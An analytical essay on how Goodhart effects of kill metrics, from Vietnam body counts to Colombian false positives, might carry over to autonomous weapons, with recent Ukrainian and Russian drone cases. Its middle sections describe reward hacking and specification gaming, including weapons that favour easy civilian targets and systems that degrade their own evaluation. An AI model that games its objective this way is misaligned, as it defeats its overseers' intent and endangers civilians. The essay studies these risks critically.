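# Which Goodhart effects of wartime kill metrics carry over to autonomous weapons

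## Kill metrics and the four ways they failed

A kill metric is a count of enemy dead, or of enemy equipment destroyed, that an armed force uses to judge how well it is fighting. The best-known example is the body count of the Vietnam War, in which American units counted the corpses they found after a battle and reported the number up the chain of command. According to Guernica's *Anything That Moves*, American forces had already counted this way in Korea in 1951. The practice also continued after Vietnam. Vice's *Why the Pentagon Has Returned to Body Counts* quotes an Army spokesman who told reporters in 2015 that air strikes were killing one senior or mid-level leader of Islamic State every two days.

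Armies that judged themselves by kill counts received false reports, defined the enemy more loosely, killed the wrong people, and neglected work that nobody counted. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Like those armies, it may be built to raise a score, possibly a number of kills. Some of the human failures might then recur and others not, depending on what caused them.

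### How the body count worked

In Normandy in 1944, an American commander could follow his progress on a map. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a history of how the US Army measured the Vietnam War, contrasts that campaign with Operation Attleboro in the autumn of 1966. American units claimed to have inflicted 1,016 casualties on a Viet Cong division. The division then refused to fight, withdrew towards Cambodia and came back once the Americans had gone. In a war without front lines, captured ground was a poor measure of who was winning.

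The strategy of attrition supplied a substitute. In February 1966 the secretaries of defense and state gave General William Westmoreland, head of the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), a list of goals for the year. He was to increase the population living in secure areas by ten percent, open more roads and railways, and destroy more enemy bases. The goal he ranked highest was to wear down enemy forces as fast as the enemy could put men into the field. Officers called the moment when enemy losses overtook replacements the "crossover point", and only a count of the dead could show whether MACV had reached it.

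The soldiers who did the killing also did much of the counting. In 1966, MACV defined a confirmed kill as a dead male of fighting age or any other dead person known to have carried arms. Units were not to report probable kills, and observers in aircraft had to apply the same criteria. Troops rarely marked the corpses, so a second patrol could count them again. According to Moïse's *The War in Numbers*, MACV headquarters also added 28 enemy soldiers, later 35, to its figure for enemy losses for every hundred known dead, on the assumption that they had died of wounds or been permanently disabled after leaving the battlefield.

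Thayer (1975), in *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972*, reprinted a November 1967 article in which Pentagon analysts gave the body count for 1966 as 55,524 and explained why people kept doubting it. The enemy carried off some bodies, jungle and swamp hid others, and artillery and bombers killed people in places nobody could inspect. Sniper fire could force troops to estimate instead of count. Most of these errors lower the number. The analysts identified one pressure to inflate it, a "very strong" temptation to exaggerate when the count made a battle look bad.

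Superiors demanded body counts faster than units could supply them. Late in 1965, as a siege lifted at a Special Forces camp at Pleiku, MACV's chief of staff wanted a body count for a briefing. The camp's commander, Major Charles Beckwith, had not yet sent anyone outside the perimeter. According to Daddis, by the time Beckwith reported forty enemy casualties, briefers in Saigon had announced five times as many.

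The body count served as a grade for units. The 25th Infantry Division ran a contest, "Best of the Pack", in which a platoon earned ten points for each "possible body count", a hundred for a captured crew-served weapon (such as a heavy machine gun) and two hundred for a captured tactical radio. It lost five hundred for each of its men killed. The balance was the platoon's "index of efficiency". The division apparently awarded points for possible kills that MACV's rule excluded.

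The count affected officers' chances of promotion. Askonas (2017) points out in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* that most held a field command for six or twelve months, which was long enough to pursue and kill an enemy but too short to build up local government. When Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara visited one division in October 1966, he showed his displeasure that its count was lower than another unit's. A low count could look like failure even without such pressure. Colonel Donald Siebert, whose brigade was responsible for local security, reviewed his tactics because they had produced few enemy dead, and concluded that the enemy was simply avoiding him. The US Army War College's *Study on Military Professionalism* (1970) drew on the views of 450 officers, who repeatedly described an ambitious commander, soon to move on, "engulfed in producing statistical results". The sample was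 not random, and the College admitted that it could not easily separate cause from effect.

Historians disagree about how much the body count influenced how the war was fought. Daddis wrote partly to correct the belief that the army measured nothing else. MACV collected figures on roads, hamlets and weapons losses, among many other things, but rarely worked out which of them mattered. Askonas, who relies on Daddis, puts the number of metrics at over 180 and says the worst damage occurred in the field, not at headquarters. He also thinks the kill totals were within fifteen or twenty percent of the truth, because artillery and bombing caused the most kills and their assessors were cautious. Moïse also doubts that overall enemy losses were seriously exaggerated, but he infers this from the fact that troops could seldom inspect bombarded areas, so the deaths nobody saw would roughly offset those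 officers invented. Even if he is right, errors that cancel across a whole country can still distort one battalion's report, and officers' careers depended on such reports.

### Goodhart's law

The body count is a common example of Goodhart's law, a principle from monetary economics. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The popular version, which Askonas applies to Vietnam, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's own wording is about a relationship between two quantities. For example, guerrilla deaths may rise as an insurgency weakens, but that relationship tends to collapse once people can earn promotion by raising the body count. The body count is a proxy, a quantity that people measure in place of the goal that matters.

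Stumborg, Blasius and colleagues, in *Goodhart's Law*, explain that direct measures of effectiveness are hard to manipulate but also hard to take, and sometimes impossible to define, so analysts settle for measures of performance, which are easier to take but also easier to manipulate. One remedy the paper offers is to collect the data in secret. Askonas makes the same point about Vietnam, arguing that the body count would have remained a useful measure if MACV had been able to take it without its units knowing. Instead, the units that reported the count were also judged by it. Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues (2025), in *The lethality paradox*, extend the concern to any measure of a force's lethality, since personnel can learn to meet the standard without acquiring the skill.

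*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can stop tracking its goal. In the regressional variant, choosing the highest score also selects for error in the score, so the battalion with the month's highest body count is probably lucky, or careless in its counting, as well as effective. In the extremal variant, very high scores occur under conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. Killing a few guerrillas may make a district safer, but killing hundreds by shelling its villages may drive survivors to join the guerrillas. In the causal variant, acting on the proxy breaks its link to the goal, as when enemy deaths have been a by-product of garrisoning a valley and a commander sends in helicopters to kill the enemy without garrisoning it. In the adversarial variant, someone with other aims exploits the proxy, like an officer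 who reports invented kills to win promotion.

Only the adversarial variant requires a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that the regressional variant is unavoidable while the proxy is inexact, so even a machine without ambition would be subject to it.

### Four failures

These variants describe how a proxy loses its connection to a goal, but the failures of kill metrics are easier to sort by what went wrong in the field. Suppose a patrol reports ten enemy dead.

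If the patrol reported ten kills but found only six bodies, the report is false under the rule in force. If it found ten bodies, but four were unarmed men whom last year's rule would have left out, the definition has changed, and the number is right under a looser rule. If the ten were properly counted but were porters who were easy to find, while the regiment the patrol had set out to stop marched past, there has been a shift of targets, in which the kills are real but of the wrong people or things. If all ten were soldiers of that regiment, but the patrol left a village unguarded to chase them, the failure is neglect, in which effort moves away from whatever isn't counted.

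Vietnam provides an example of each, though not always from the body count itself. The Pleiku figure was a false report. Moïse's account of October 1967 gives a clear example of a changed definition. MACV stopped including militias and political personnel in its total for enemy strength, and the total fell from 295,840 to 235,852, even though the figures for guerrillas and support troops had risen. Changing who counts as an enemy can also change the body count, as it did in free-fire zones, where troops could treat almost anyone they met as an enemy.

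The clearest example of a metric changing which targets forces chose comes from South Vietnam's coastal patrols. In 1964 American advisers began to grade the patrols by the number of fishing boats they searched each month. The searches were all real, but a Vietnamese commander recalled that the patrols went where boats were close together instead of where they were more likely to meet the insurgents.

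After Operation Masher, six weeks of fighting on the Bong Son Plain in early 1966, the US Army neglected pacification, the work of securing villages and building support for the government. The 1st Cavalry Division had killed 1,342 of the enemy by its own count, and the fighting had destroyed fifteen hamlets, but the general in charge had no troops to spare for pacification. The Viet Cong returned when the division left.

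One event can combine several failures. In the *falsos positivos* cases, Colombian soldiers shifted their targets by killing civilians, then filed false reports that the victims were guerrillas killed in combat.

### How a machine comes to have a score

A machine's objective is what people have built, trained or told it to bring about, as measured by whoever or whatever scores it. A kill objective rewards the number or value of enemies killed or equipment destroyed. An area-denial objective rewards keeping people or vehicles out of a defined area. The scorer is the person, sensor or program that determines what counts as a success. A credited kill is anything the scorer counts as a kill, even if the victim was not a lawful target or did not die.

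Many AI systems learn their behaviour instead of following rules written by a programmer. The part that learns is usually a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers. Training means repeatedly running the network, scoring the result and adjusting the numbers slightly to improve the score. A classifier, which labels what a camera or radar picks up, typically trains on examples that people have labelled. A false alarm is an error in which it labels a civilian or a harmless object as a target.

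Reinforcement learning suits tasks in which nobody can supply the right answer at every step. A program, called the agent, observes its situation and acts, and a reward function returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for turning observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total of rewards over a whole run, usually written as the average value of

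r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward at the first step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Best of the Pack" was already close to a reward function: plus ten for a body, plus two hundred for a radio, minus five hundred for a dead comrade. If programmers put those values into a simulated battle, training will favour any behaviour that raises the total, including behaviour that nobody had in mind when setting the points.

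The word "reward" is slightly misleading, because the agent need not enjoy it or even keep receiving it after training. A finished weapon can run a fixed policy without computing a score, and its behaviour will still reflect what the score favoured in training. Other weapons search during operation, for instance by comparing possible flight paths and taking the one with the most predicted kills. A ministry that buys whichever drone destroyed the most targets in trials is also selecting by score. Training, search during operation and this kind of procurement are all optimizers, because each searches among options for the highest score. When an optimizer earns a high score in a way that satisfies the objective as written but defeats its purpose, researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking.

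Whether each of the four failures carries over to a particular autonomous weapon depends on what the failure requires and whether the weapon has it. A failure may require a motive such as the wish for promotion, an ability to influence the scorer, or freedom to choose targets, or it may require only a gap between the score and the goal. Knowing that a weapon has no career to advance therefore settles little. The requirements can differ even within one kind of failure. An officer who invents fifty corpses needs a reason to lie, but two patrols can count the same corpse twice simply because nobody marked it.

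## Three views of what carries over to machines

Writers on military AI disagree about which failures would remain if machines replaced soldiers. Some trace the failures to human weaknesses that machines lack, such as fear, anger and ambition. Others blame the objective, and expect problems from any system that pursues a flawed score hard enough. Still others blame the organization that sets the objective, counts the results and reports them upward. Most of this work is about weapons or machine learning in general, so applying it to kill metrics often requires inference.

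### The human-weakness view

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that armed robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. He compares robots with soldiers as they actually behave, citing a 2006 report by the Surgeon General's Office on American troops in Iraq. Seventeen percent of the soldiers and marines agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents, and just under ten percent said their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish a mission. Forty-five percent of the soldiers and 60 percent of the marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. A soldier who regards every civilian as an insurgent has loosened the definition of the enemy, and comrades who don't report him let a false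 report stand.

Unlike these soldiers, Arkin's robot would not need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire when a target is uncertain, even if the enemy then destroys it. Its designers could leave out anger and fear. It could carry better sensors and combine information faster. It also would not need to dismiss evidence that contradicts an earlier belief, a habit that may have contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers could also monitor everyone's conduct "independently and objectively" and report violations. For example, it could report the correct count if a patrol found six bodies and claimed ten kills.

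Arkin lists external pressure "to produce a high body count" among eleven possible explanations for war crimes, along with others such as revenge, frustration and poor training. A robot would not feel that pressure, but superiors could direct it instead at the people who program the robot or decide where to send it. Arkin's case is therefore stronger for failures that begin with a soldier's fear or desire for revenge than for those that begin with a general's demand for a higher body count.

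Arkin does not expect perfect robots, and he counts telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remain. Article 36's *War criminality* (2022), a paper by a group that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, quotes a bolder summary of his thinking, in which robots would be incapable of breaking the laws of war. Arkin (2020), in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, is more cautious. He would accept autonomous weapons only if they outperformed soldiers on noncombatant casualties, and he supports a moratorium until they prove safe and effective. To apply that test, someone would have to count the dead and decide which of them were noncombatants.

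In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, uses decades of psychological research to support Arkin's comparison. He thinks critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealized soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and controls emotion. In one study he cites, 59 percent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to follow an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. In another, operators of the American Patriot air-defence system judged an aircraft differently depending on the order in which they received the same information. Training seems to help little. In a simulation of air defence at sea, experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees.

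Heller argues that an autonomous weapon executes a targeting rule rather than deciding whom to kill. Such a rule might be to fire if a camera image matches one in a database with more than 95 percent probability, and otherwise to keep searching. The people who write the rule work in "the cooler moments before combat begins", when they are less tired and frightened and have time to consider alternatives. They might also program the weapon not to attack any target it has identified as civilian, even if a commander orders it to. Heller expects the order or the programming to leave a trace in the weapon's system if someone deliberately uses it to commit a war crime.

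Heller writes about the law of armed conflict, so applying the argument to kill metrics is an inference. A rule like the one above includes no kill count, so the weapon would fire at the same images whether its unit was winning or losing a contest like "Best of the Pack". But distance from the fighting does not prevent every failure. Staff at MACV headquarters dropped the militias from its total, and a calm, well-rested programmer could likewise lower the 95 percent threshold because a superior wanted more kills.

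### The objective view

A flawed score can cause failures even if nobody is frightened, angry or ambitious. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains such failures by distinguishing three levels of specification. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, such as a robot that moves a mug quickly without breaking anything. The design specification is the proxy the designer writes down, perhaps a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalizes it for being slow. The revealed specification is what the robot actually does.

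The primer covers machine learning in general, but its levels also fit a kill objective. Suppose an army wants a drone to stop a regiment from reaching a town, and its programmers award a point for every vehicle the drone's camera records as burning. If the drone sets fire to abandoned trucks while the regiment drives past, it meets the design specification but not the ideal one. Rudner and Toner describe this as obeying "the letter, not the spirit" of the designer's rules. They think better rules are hard to write because complex goals are hard to express in simple equations and designers cannot foresee every situation. Even a simple objective is hard for a machine to learn if reaching it takes many decisions in sequence, and all of these difficulties apply to stopping a regiment.

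Such behaviour does not require dishonesty. Rudner and Toner describe a captive dolphin in Mississippi that received fish for bringing rubbish to its handler. It hid rubbish in a corner of its pool and tore off small pieces to earn more fish. Computer programs can behave similarly without any appetite. In a racing game, a program controlling a boat learned to circle for points instead of finishing the race.

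*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines reward hacking as optimization that shifts a system's behaviour towards whatever maximizes a proxy reward while worsening performance on the true objective, which nobody can observe directly. Early in training, a higher proxy reward usually does reflect better work. A weapon could therefore improve on both measures in its first trials and later get worse on the true objective. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical guide, gives the example of a drone that earns reward for coverage by hovering near its users while its battery runs dangerously low.

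So far the scorer has stayed fixed, and the system has only found behaviour that the scorer overvalues. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) calls this the Goodhart regime. The system moves effort from what the evaluation omits to what it covers, so a more complete evaluation helps. In the Campbell regime, which the paper conjectures but does not prove, a capable system degrades the evaluation itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares an AI system tampering with its own reward to a corporation that tries to influence the law directly instead of looking for loopholes in it.

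Colijn and Podar (2025) apply the idea to weapons in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a white paper for the campaign group Encode Justice. The paper criticizes a draft text from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons for relying too heavily on testing. In its example of reward hacking, a system meant to reduce the enemy's presence scores higher when it detects less gunfire, so it starts to attack anything loud, including construction sites and fireworks. In another example, a weapon that adapts in the field begins by attacking the enemy's supplies and moves on to civilian bridges and power plants.

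Colijn and Podar invented these scenarios, which illustrate the argument but cannot show how often a weapon would behave this way. The gunfire example also assumes a weapon that can choose among many kinds of target. A missile that can home only on radar signals could not attack a firework display, however badly its designers chose the score. Rudner and Toner similarly expect little serious harm while machine learning stays in simple, narrow uses, where people will often notice a problem quickly. They worry more about subtle errors that pass every test and appear only after long use or on a large scale. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), which proposes ways to judge whether military AI is ready for use, also expresses doubt that testing can settle the matter, describing complete assurance that a system will follow its commanders' intentions as "arguably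 impossible", especially in an open-ended environment.

### The organizational view

When an autonomous weapon carries out an attack, people still set the goals and judge the results. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the attack, and assessing whether it worked. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase, acting on general decisions that people made earlier, such as which types of target to strike. Decision-support systems, which give people information and recommendations, can also help to draw up target lists and assess damage.

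Blanchard and Bruun make this comparison to help governments decide how to regulate the two technologies, but it also matters for kill metrics. A weapon that only carries out the attack doesn't set the kill objective or report the result to headquarters, and much of what went wrong with the body count happened in those other phases. McNamara showed his displeasure after the fighting, and staff at MACV's headquarters added an allowance for later enemy losses without visiting a battlefield. Both practices would have continued even if drones had replaced every rifleman.

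The organization also decides how much autonomy a weapon has. The Patriot system has a manual mode, in which an operator must engage the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it automatically. Blanchard and Bruun use the term "control architecture" for the arrangements that determine who may authorize a system's use, under what conditions and with how much automation. A poor control architecture can leave people formally in charge of decisions they barely examine, a risk that Blanchard and Bruun see in Israel's Gospel target-recommendation system. They also describe a "many hands problem", in which a weapon's behaviour reflects choices by many people, from its designers to its users. If each person loosens the targeting rules slightly, no one may feel responsible for the combined effect.

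In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz draw on the history of systematic killing to challenge the belief that killing without emotion is morally better. According to a Utrecht University summary, their comparisons include Nazi practices of classifying people, and they argue that routine, computerized targeting weakens the sense of responsibility of those who carry it out. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) also discusses routine and dehumanization, and argues that favourable claims about autonomous weapons' compliance with the law are weak. In Tank's *Elke Schwarz*, Schwarz extends the criticism to target-finding software, which she says draws people into an accelerated chain of action that prioritizes speed and scale.

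These arguments concern moral restraint rather than counting, so they apply to kill metrics only if people who feel less responsible for a death are also less inclined to ask whether the victim belonged in the total. That is plausible, but Arkin could answer that many of the soldiers in the Iraq survey would not have reported a wrongful killing either. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) continued the dispute with Heller as a reply in a journal symposium on his article.

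Armies can also keep investing in measurement without good evidence that it helps. During the Vietnam War, the US Air Force used computers to process data from sensors in the jungles of Laos so it could attack North Vietnamese supply lines. According to a Carnegie Endowment paper (2025), the expensive project was mildly successful at best, and the enemy easily fooled it. By the end of the Cold War, NATO had still built its own systems for collecting and processing battlefield data, without conclusive evidence that systematic targeting worked.

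Arkin and Heller also blame people, but mainly those who fight. If the cause lies higher in the chain of command, using robots that feel no fear does not remove it. A better objective does not remove it either if the commanders who approve it can replace it when they dislike the numbers.

### Five questions that divide the views

The views lead to different predictions on five questions, though most of these predictions extend what the authors wrote.

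One point of disagreement is whether autonomous weapons optimize a score at all. If Heller's description is right, a finished weapon applies fixed rules and should behave the same way whether or not anyone counts its kills. According to the objective view, the optimizing may have happened in training, so a weapon trained intensively on a kill score should stray further from its purpose than one trained lightly. According to the organizational view, the army does the optimizing, so even weapons with hand-written rules should attack more freely over the years as officials keep buying the versions with the most kills.

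The three views also differ on whether a score can be false without anyone lying. The Colombian soldiers in the *falsos positivos* cases plainly lied. If false scores come from people like them, machines should leave only sensor errors, which would make the count too low about as often as too high. If false scores come from the objective, the errors should mostly raise the weapon's score, because training rewards any behaviour that the scorer mistakes for a kill, such as firing again at a tank that is already burning. On the organizational view, the weapon's log could be accurate and the briefing still as false as the one about Pleiku.

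It also matters who changes the definition of the enemy. Arkin's survey figures suggest that angry or frightened troops loosen it in the field, so a machine's definition should hold until someone reprograms it. But the definition could also shift without anyone deciding to change it. A classifier that misses fewer targets will usually raise more false alarms, and if its training score rewards credited kills heavily and penalizes false alarms lightly, it will learn to label more people as targets. On the organizational view, officials change the definition by adding a category of target or lowering a confidence threshold, and one software update could apply their decision to every weapon in the force.

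The three views differ most on whether a score alone would lead a weapon to favour defenceless targets. Soldiers may choose easy targets because armed ones shoot back, but a robot that its commander is willing to lose has no such reason. The human-weakness view therefore predicts that the preference should disappear. The objective view predicts that it will remain wherever easy kills count as much as difficult ones. Suppose a drone needs thirty minutes to attack an armed fighter and succeeds half the time, but needs ten minutes to kill an unarmed porter and almost always succeeds. In an hour it can expect to kill one fighter or nearly six porters. If the scorer credits porters, a drone that maximizes kills will attack them even though it has no concern for its own safety. If the organization is the cause, the outcome should depend on how commanders grade their units. Drone crews graded like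 South Vietnam's coastal patrols could send their aircraft wherever kills are easiest.

Finally, the views differ on whether machines would make neglect worse. Arkin notes that robots can cover larger areas for longer without sleep, so they might guard a village that tired troops would leave. On the objective view, neglect would get worse, because a soldier sent to kill guerrillas usually knows that the army also wants the village to survive, whereas an optimizer gives no weight to the village unless the score or a fixed rule includes it. If the organization is at fault, the neglect should appear more in budgets and deployments than in the weapon's behaviour. An army with thousands of drones that can kill and none that can build up a local government may assign more of its people and money to killing, even if every drone works as intended.

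## Whether an autonomous weapon optimizes a score

A sceptic can accept that anti-tank mines and anti-radiation missiles sometimes kill the wrong people and still doubt that either could game a kill metric, because neither optimizes a score. An anti-tank mine explodes when something heavy enough presses on it, whether that is a tank or a bus, and it cannot move to a busier road to destroy more vehicles. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, is more selective, but it also applies a rule that engineers wrote before launch.

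Many existing weapons support the sceptic. In *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, Wood (2023) notes that the definition of autonomous weapons used by the US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross covers anti-radiation missiles and the Phalanx, a gun many navies use against incoming missiles. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) writes that autonomous systems "will do precisely what they are programmed to do", which makes them reliable in the conditions their designers expected and brittle in others. The dangers he describes are errors. A weapon that misidentifies its targets could keep firing until it runs out of ammunition, and others of the same type could fail in the same way at the same time.

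Scharre's sentence is less reassuring when the program is a neural network that learned its rule by being trained to score well. Even a weapon with a hand-written rule may have been adopted only because it scored better than competing weapons.

### Training, operation and selection

Training optimizes a score before anyone launches the weapon, and that score may have nothing to do with killing. A recognition network, for example, scores well by labelling pictures correctly.

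A weapon that optimizes in operation, such as one that picks the route with the most predicted kills, still computes its score as it flies. Changing the score would change its behaviour at once, without retraining. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), similarly distinguishes systems that execute algorithms people have programmed from systems that can decide how to achieve a goal.

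Developers and armies select between versions of a weapon by keeping the ones with the best record. The Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone made of foam and plywood, came into mass production this way. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that volunteers and civilian engineers first built it in garages, and that the state paid to expand production after it had worked at the front. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 of the far more expensive Lancets.

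An army can select like this without a formal score, but hit rate is an obvious candidate for one. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that autonomous navigation raises the hit rate of small piloted drones from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) quotes Bondar's estimate that such systems often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. An army has good reason to want both improvements, but neither figure measures whether the targets were worth hitting.

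Selection by hits can therefore bias a drone that only recognizes objects. Suppose a company flies two versions of its software a hundred times each. Version A is good at finding tanks under camouflage netting, and it hits 30 vehicles, 20 of them tanks. Version B was trained on photographs that happened to contain more trucks, and it hits 50 vehicles, 5 of them tanks. An army that buys by the number of vehicles hit will choose version B, and its drones will destroy mostly trucks, although neither version contains a kill count and nobody told version B to prefer trucks.

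Errors that don't hurt the buyer can also survive selection. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, argues that even if the algorithms were wrong a quarter of the time, the number of cheap drones would make up for it. This is true for an attacker who counts an error only as a wasted drone. That attacker would have little reason to pay for a version that hit fewer civilians by mistake.

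The results of selection can feed back into training. Ukraine retrains publicly available AI models on battlefield data, according to Breaking Defense. Bondar describes a Russian system, Mushtra-E, that automatically retrains recognition networks and accepts only trusted data from the user's own aircraft. If a unit saves mainly the recordings of flights that ended in a hit, the next network will learn most about the kinds of target that earlier versions already hit.

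### Weapons that follow a fixed rule

Any optimizing of a mine, a Phalanx or an anti-radiation missile happens during development and purchasing, when engineers adjust the rule it follows until it performs well in tests and officials choose between finished products. The weapon itself has little freedom to exploit a badly chosen score, although an anti-radiation missile can search an area for a radar.

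Many of the drones that news reports describe as AI weapons are close to this type. On the mass-produced Molniya, an operator picks a target and locks on to it. If jamming then cuts the radio link, software follows the contrast and movement in the camera image. Bondar says the software does not classify the target. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, sells a similar module called Underdog. According to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), the pilot frames an object on a screen and approves the attack, and by the summer of 2025 the module could complete the attack from two kilometres away. By the end of that year, the company had supplied front-line units with more than 50,000 modules.

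Tracking software does optimize something, because it keeps correcting the drone's course to get closer to the target. But it can't switch to another target that would score higher. It may still lose the target or follow the wrong car, as a fixed-rule weapon might.

It is fairly cheap to make a weapon that can track a target also able to find one. Molfar Intelligence Institute says that a computer the size of a credit card is enough to navigate by camera or follow a chosen object. Detecting and classifying possible targets takes a more powerful computer, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars.

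### Drones that recognize targets

Developers optimize a drone's onboard target-recognition network during training by rewarding correct labels. People also decide which categories it learns and where the drone flies. In flight, the software typically gives each object it recognizes a category and a confidence value, and a separate rule determines which object to attack. If the rule is to attack the object with the highest confidence value, the drone will favour whatever most resembles its training pictures. That can produce a strange choice of targets even though nothing on board counts kills. The categories and confidence thresholds raise separate problems, because changing them changes who counts as an enemy.

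A rule that ranks targets by value is closer to a kill objective. A Ukrainian general said that Russia's MS001 drone identifies targets and selects those with the highest priority, according to TechSpot. In Odessa Journal's *Ukrainians have created an AI for drones*, a developer at the Ukrainian company ZIR System says its software can follow several targets and prioritize one. The priority could come from a short list that puts tanks above trucks, or from a calculation that weighs a target's value against the chance of hitting it. Only the calculation gives the drone much room to pass over a difficult target for an easier one. According to The New York Times, further training could enable software like NORDA's to rank targets by replacement cost or degree of menace.

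Designers can also narrow the gap between the score and the goal. Grey Dynamics' *Cinder* describes a drone whose heat camera checks whether a vehicle's engine is running, to distinguish a working tank from a burned-out one. The manufacturer can change the list of target categories for each mission, so the same aircraft may be much more selective on one flight than on the next.

Ukrainians have described drones that find and strike targets without an operator. The founder of the Ukrainian company X-Drone told The New York Times that the company had trained software to search for a stationary target, such as an oil-storage tank, and hit it without a pilot. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports that the Khartia brigade uses Bumblebee drones that can pick out a particular target from a database and guide themselves to it, with or without a pilot.

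The account that describes the fewest limits on targets comes from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. In June 2026 he described a single test in which quadcopters flew to the front line and then switched to a "Terminator mode". InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that the software was supposed to find and attack any target in a given area. Piloted drones sent to inspect the result found a couple of dead Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. The story rests on a manufacturer's word and on an inference about what killed the soldiers. If it is accurate, the software chose the victims within an area that people had chosen, but an instruction to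 attack any target gives the software no basis for ranking targets.

Russia's V2U attack drone may have had more freedom. Bondar concludes that it is probably fully autonomous, partly because those that Ukraine intercepted in October and November 2025 had no modem or other link to an operator. Its computer reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely available object-recognition network. She also cites a May 2025 report that seven V2Us left their planned mission after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. If software did this unaided, it abandoned the assigned mission to attack a crowd, which suggests that it was optimizing a score. But the V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still carried modems, so an operator may have redirected the group. A simple instruction to attack whatever the network recognizes could also explain the attack.

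### The Zaporizhzhia drone

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. On 24 August, The New York Times reported that the drone had been operating without human control. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes that investigation and gives the fullest account of the evidence. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Molniyas that struck the city had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Investigators found Jetson Orin computers inside, and the one in the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted. It held pictures of the terrain that could keep the drone on course, and code that showed what kinds of target the drone had learned to recognize and attack.

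Ukrainian experts and officials worked out from this how the attack probably went. An operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station. As it approached, its software looked for something it had learned to recognize, apparently propane tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there before reaching them.

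So the software probably chose a final target, but it did not choose the three people who died. People had already decided to send an explosive drone to a petrol station. Neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions a kill count, a ranking of targets or any reward for casualties. If the developers trained the network in the usual way, they scored it on recognizing objects correctly. The deaths are better evidence of the brittleness Scharre described than of specification gaming.

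This reconstruction comes from one side in the war. The New York Times photographed computers from two other drones, but its article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. A ranking rule could also exist in unpublished code.

### How common target-choosing drones are

Bondar called the Zaporizhzhia attack the first documented case of an autonomous Russian drone killing civilians. Such drones remain a small part of the war. In late 2025, The New York Times found that fully human-controlled drones far outnumbered semi-autonomous ones and caused most battlefield wounds. Meduza reported in August 2026 that both armies had used machine vision on a large scale only to finish attacks on targets an operator had already chosen. Russia had been testing drones without operators over Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukraine was running its own tests in Crimea. In September,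 McAuliffe (2026) wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that such weapons did not yet dominate the battlefield but plausibly could within a few years.

The tests have continued. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use an autonomous guidance system. She also cites analysts who believe recent daytime raids are used to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks.

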